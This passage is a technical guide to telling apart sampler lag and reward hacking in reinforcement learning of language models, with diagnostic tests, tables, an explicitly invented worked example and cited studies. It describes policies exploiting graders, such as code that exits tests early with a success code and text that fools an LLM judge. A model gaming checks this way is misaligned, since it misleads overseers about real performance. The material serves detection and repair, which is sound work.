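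Reading the rollouts matters even when reward is rising, as *Learning to Present* (2026) shows. The paper trained an agent to make slides, with a bonus of 0.01 for each step that a tool reported as successful. One tool, which reviewed the slide deck, reported success every time, and the agent ended up calling almost nothing else. Meanwhile, its average reward rose from about −1.0 to around −0.1. The paper presents this rise as evidence of "meaningful policy refinement" in one place and as full collapse in another.

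Ranking the samples by advantage shows which ones training will reinforce. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did this for a student model that learned from its own responses, with rewards based on a teacher model's probabilities. The researchers divided the untrained student's responses into ten equal groups by average advantage and compared the groups' correctness, length and repetition. Pathological responses were rare but had high advantages, and training amplified them. Runs recovered from collapse when these responses were masked.

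Reading the responses shows what the policy now does, but a reader who sees repeated words cannot tell whether lag or the grader led the policy to produce them. Masking the suspicious samples tests whether they contributed to the failure. If training stays healthy without them, they probably did. But masking also reduces the amount of data in each update, so a control run should remove the same number of ordinary responses.

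### Test 3: compare the timing of the logs

The developer plots each reward against the sampler version that produced the rollout, and plots KL, ESS and gradient norm against the learner's update number. They mark weight transfers, restarts and grader changes on the same chart.

Either lag or an exploit can make the reward jump at a weight transfer, because the sampler changes only at transfers. The size of the jump is more informative than its timing. If the learner was improving by 0.2 points per update, a lag of 16 updates can explain a jump of about 3 points, but not a jump of 20 points.

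An exploit can also lower the ESS. Suppose the sampler exploits the grader in 10% of its responses and the learner does so in 50%, with nothing else changed. The exploiting responses have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.56, so the ESS ratio is

$$\frac{1}{0.1\times 5^2 + 0.9\times 0.56^2} \approx 0.36.$$

A low ESS may come before a collapse or result from an exploit that is spreading quickly. The KL divergence between sampler and learner would be easy to miss, at only 0.0004 per token in 1,000-token responses.

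Other logged metrics are just as ambiguous. Verma reads a sudden rise in KL from the initial model as a sign of either reward hacking or instability. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports temporary spikes in gradient norm in search agents, with no lasting harm. Either an exploit or lag could trigger an alarm based on update direction, since Deng and colleagues found larger shifts in hacking runs.

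A more useful test is to compare held-out progress with training progress, as *Predictable GRPO* does. Reward hacking makes the held-out score fall behind the training reward. Lag alone should put the held-out score ahead while the model is improving, because that score comes from newer weights than the logged reward.

Timing can rule out a possible cause that appeared only after the reward curve became strange. But a change that came earlier is not necessarily the cause, because a third change, such as a new set of prompts, may have affected both.

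### Test 4: restart at zero lag

The developer now restores both the weights and the optimizer state from a checkpoint saved before the event. The learner makes one update per batch, and the sampler gets the new weights after every update. This removes the bias caused by delayed weight transfers, which Song and colleagues analysed.

A restart clears the queue and changes the random samples, which alone could remove the event, so a second restart at the normal lag is needed as a control. Both runs should use the same prompt order, because a different order could postpone an exploit beyond the end of the rerun. In the SimHack experiments by Deng and colleagues, the prompt orders that did best in simulation delayed hacking in real training.

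*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling* also follows two good practices for such comparisons. It confirms the lag from the logged policy versions instead of relying on the configuration, and it reports checkpoint scores without smoothing them or choosing the best checkpoint. The second practice matters because the best checkpoint can come from a run that later collapses. When Yang and colleagues varied only the lag, the run at lag 1 stayed near 0.30 on the evaluation benchmark, while the run at lag 8 reached about 0.34 before falling to about 0.14 by step 449.

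The runs should cover the same number of updates, which takes longer at low lag. In *RLAX* (2025), a looser staleness limit reduced the average step time from 75 to 45 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model, with similar gains per step. At those speeds, 200 updates would take about 4.2 hours with the tighter limit and 2.5 hours with the looser one.

If the exploit appears again in a rerun at zero lag, it does not need lag. Its absence is much weaker evidence and does not show that the grader is safe, because the policy may simply not have found the exploit. Suppose the policy produces the exploit once in 10,000 responses and each update uses 512 responses. Over 40 updates, 13% of reruns would contain no example, and many others would contain only one or two.

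### Test 5: cross lag with the grader

The last test compares four kinds of run from the same earlier checkpoint, combining zero or normal lag with the original or a repaired grader. All four are scored on the same independent measure. Which runs fail suggests what to repair.

| Where the event appears | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| At normal lag, with either grader | Lag | Send weights more often, lower the learning rate or change the correction |
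| With the original grader, at either lag | Exploit | Repair the grader and restart from before the exploit |
| Only at normal lag with the original grader | Lag and exploit together | Repair the grader first, then test the lag again |
| In all four | Neither is necessary | Check engine mismatch, learning rate and data |

This test needs several seeds per arm. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) trained agents inside learned simulations, a different field from language models, and five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of GPU but not on another. If every run has a 5-in-8 chance of collapse regardless of lag, then with one run per arm there is a 23% chance that the normal-lag run will collapse and the zero-lag run won't. With four seeds per arm, the chance that all four collapse at normal lag and none do at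 zero lag is 0.3%.

A grader repaired to block an exploit usually accepts fewer responses, so more groups may fail completely and give no gradient. The developer should rescore a few stored batches with the new grader and count the groups with mixed rewards. Otherwise, if the hacking stops because the model has stopped learning, the developer could mistake that for a successful repair.

General stabilizers, such as a KL penalty, cannot replace this experiment because they can help with either problem. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared ways of adding a KL penalty to asynchronous training at lags of 5, 10 and 20. In tests on maths and arithmetic tasks, two versions kept training stable, while two others and the run without a penalty did not. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but mostly by preventing useful learning, since accuracy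 stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

*ProRetrieval* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write search programs for an online shop. With GRPO, the score peaked at 0.809 at step 300, declined after step 550 and fell sharply by step 1,200. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it peaked at 0.808 and stayed stable. The paper attributes the decline to programs that exploited loopholes in the reward. But DAPO changed the clipping and sample selection, not the grader, so the comparison supports unstable training at least as much as an exploit. If the curve shows the training reward, an exploit should also have raised it. The paper credits DAPO's higher upper clipping bound with limiting positive updates, although a higher bound permits larger ones. Running GRPO with a repaired grader would have tested the exploit explanation directly.

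### The results to expect

The table assumes that only one of the two problems is present and that the reruns last long enough for it to appear.

| Curve and cause | Fresh samples | Zero lag, original grader | Normal lag, repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau from lag | Both scores rise, or both are flat although many groups have mixed rewards | Logged reward rises | Plateau remains |
| Plateau from an exploit | Training score is flat and well above the independent score | Plateau remains | Reward starts lower, then rises with the independent score |
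| Jump from lag | Both scores hardly change across the jump | Rise is gradual | Jump remains |
| Jump from an exploit | Only the training score jumps | Jump returns, perhaps at another update | No jump |
| Collapse from lag | Both scores are low | No collapse | Collapse returns |
| Collapse from an exploit | Independent score is low; training score may still be high | Collapse returns | No collapse |

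The runs in *GAC* fit the fifth row because only the runs with stale samples collapsed. In the last row, the training score falls only if the exploit stops earning reward, for instance because the policy's text becomes too damaged to pass. The repair for a plateau, in the first row, depends on whether fresh scores are rising or flat. If they are rising, only the log is out of date and training needs no change. If they are flat, the learner may be losing too much gradient to clipping or masking.

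### A full diagnosis with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A coding model trains on 512 responses per update, and its sampler gets new weights every 16 updates. Logged reward is 41% at update 400 and 68% at update 448. At update 576, it suddenly falls below 15%.

The developer generates fresh samples by running the checkpoints from updates 400, 448 and 592 on the same 500 problems, with one response per problem from each checkpoint. Generating these 1,500 responses takes about as much compute as generating three training batches. Every response that passes the hidden tests also passes the training grader.

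| Checkpoint | Training grader | Hidden tests | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 41% | 39% | 2% |
| 448 | 68% | 37% | 31% |
| 592 | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The jump is almost entirely false passes, so the developer needs to fix the grader. If both scores had stayed near 40%, that would have meant the policy had not changed, and the developer would only have had to plot the rewards by sampler version. The collapse is real on both measures, but its cause is still unknown.

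Between updates 400 and 448, the training score changed from fail to pass on 150 problems. The developer reads 40 of the newly passing responses and finds that 36 end the test program early with an exit code that signals success. The grader should count such an exit as a failure. Most responses from update 592 repeat one line until they reach the length limit, and both graders reject them.

The logged reward rises in steps at updates 416, 432 and 448, when weights are transferred. Any change in the policy would appear at a transfer, so these steps are not evidence of lag. The ESS ratio drops from 0.60 to 0.30 while the exploit spreads, recovers to 0.50, then falls to 0.05 at update 565, shortly before the collapse. The second drop makes lag a plausible cause of the collapse, so shortening the transfer interval is worth trying, though it may not help.

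The developer restarts from update 400 with zero lag and the original grader. False passes reach 30% by update 436, so the exploit does not depend on lag, and shortening the interval would not remove it. The run has not collapsed by update 650, whereas a control restart at normal lag collapses at update 590. This supports a lag-related cause for the collapse, but one pair of runs could differ by chance.

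**Crossing.** Four seeds in each of four arms run from update 400 to update 650.

| Lag and grader | Runs with the exploit | Runs that collapsed | Hidden tests, surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | – |
| Normal, repaired | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 44% |
| Zero, original | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 34% |
| Zero, repaired | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 51% |

The exploit comes from the grader, while the collapse is linked to lag. All seven collapses were among the eight lagged runs, which would have a probability of about 1 in 1,400 if lag made no difference. The run needs both repairs, because repairing the grader alone does not prevent collapse and removing the lag alone leaves the exploit in place. Four runs collapsed with the exploitable grader and three with the repaired one, a difference too small to show that the exploit made collapse more likely.

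The developer repairs the grader and restarts from update 400, before the exploit became common. Training with zero lag would lose the speed of asynchronous training, so in the next trial the developer sends weights every four updates and keeps the learning rate the same. This trial has to last as long as the planned run.

### When lag and an exploit act together

In a lagged run, the logged exploit rate trails the learner's true rate. If an exploit grows from 10% to 50% of the learner's responses in seven updates, a log that lags by seven updates still shows 10% when the true rate is 50%, so a developer who plans to stop at 10% would stop too late. Scoring a small fresh sample from the learner every few updates avoids this delay.

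After the grader is fixed, the queue still holds scores from the old version. With 60 prompts waiting and 12 used per update, as in the earlier queueing example based on the runs of Li and colleagues, the learner would train on old scores for another five updates. A group can also contain scores from both versions. If all eight responses in a group use the same exploit, but the old grader scored four of them 1 and the new grader scored the other four 0, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The pipeline should store the grader's version with each reward so that the developer can rescore or discard the old rollouts and recompute the advantages for whole groups.

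Old scores can last much longer in a replay buffer, which keeps rollouts for repeated use. The system in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) stores each response with its reward and alternates between favouring recent samples and high-reward ones. If a faulty grader had given exploits high scores, the reward-based selection would keep returning them to training after the grader was fixed.

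An unstable run can also drift into text that the grader accepts by mistake. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a collapsed policy wrote only short openings such as "Solution", which its language-model judge kept marking as correct. Verma describes a similar pattern in which the text turns into nonsense while reward stays flat or rises and a separate judge's score falls. Giving the grader such text directly is a quick check. If the text passes, the grader needs repair, regardless of what first made the policy produce it. The runs with a repaired grader then show whether the text still appears when it isn't rewarded.

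An exploit that spreads quickly can also make the queued samples less representative of the learner, as in the example where the ESS ratio fell to 0.36. The resulting noise could start a collapse that neither the exploit nor the lag would have caused alone. In the crossed experiment, only the runs with normal lag and the original grader would then collapse. Shortening the lag or fixing the grader would prevent the collapse, but shortening the lag alone would leave a policy that still cheats.

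### Does lag make exploits more or less likely?

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. It varied the age of the samples in a task of summarizing Reddit posts and measured quality separately from the training reward. It used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to relabel a set of human preferences, then trained a 410-million-parameter reward model on the new labels. The policy, also with 410 million parameters, learned from the smaller model's scores. Quality was the share of the policy's summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones. This share was 25.4% before reinforcement learning.

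In each round, the researchers generated $N$ batches of 512 summaries from the policy and then updated it once on each batch, so the lag ran from 0 to $N-1$ updates. They tried values of $N$ from 1 to 64, with 256 updates in every run. At $N = 64$, the average lag was 31.5 updates and the policy generated new data only four times.

With PPO, the gold win rate was highest at $N = 1$, almost the same at $N = 2$, and fell as $N$ increased further. The researchers also plotted the win rate against how far the policy had moved from its initial version, using the initial model's perplexity on the new summaries as an estimate of KL. In that plot, all values of $N$ lay on roughly the same curve. Lag slowed the policy's progress along the curve but didn't change its win rate at a given distance.

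This suggests that lag delays overoptimization, measured in updates, but does not prevent it. The result is only indirect evidence about exploits, because the comparison does not show how far the smaller reward model's score and the gold score diverged at each lag. The summaries were also at most 128 tokens long, and results for a learned reward model may not apply to a test suite with a single loophole.

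Other changes did shift the relationship between quality and distance. Making up to three updates on the same batch increased the win rate per generated sample for the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, but the policies had to move further to reach the same win rate. With a larger reward model, policies reached the same win rate at a smaller distance, which indicates less overoptimization. Training became more tolerant of stale samples with a larger policy, but not with a larger reward model. Online DPO, which trains on the contrast between a better and a worse response, tolerated stale samples best and was the only method to learn reasonably well at $N = 64$.

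Noukhovitch and colleagues also compared synchronous training with a truly asynchronous pipeline with a one-step lag. They measured chat performance by win rate against human-written answers and maths performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training run | Synchronous score | Asynchronous score | Synchronous minutes | Asynchronous minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 8B, online DPO | 57.2% | 57.2% | 213 | 154 |
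| Chat, 8B, PPO | 53.0% | 52.6% | 507 | 446 |
| Maths, 1B, online DPO | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 | 129 |

The main text gives 230 and 142 minutes for the first row, so the exact speed-up is uncertain. GPT-4o both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the chat answers, as the gold model did in the summary task. A single step of lag did not reduce quality in these runs, but that is weak evidence about exploits at lags of eight or more steps.

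No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often policies learn an exploit while varying only the lag. Lag could delay an exploit by keeping it rare in the training data for longer, but asynchronous training also makes more updates per hour. At the step times in *RLAX*, training at the higher lag makes 1.67 times as many updates per hour, so an exploit would take more hours to appear only if it needed more than 1.67 times as many updates.

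A lower exploit rate in a lagged run could also mean that the model learned less overall. An experiment to test this would plant a known loophole, run several seeds at each lag, and compare exploit rates both after the same number of updates and at the same level of genuine task performance.
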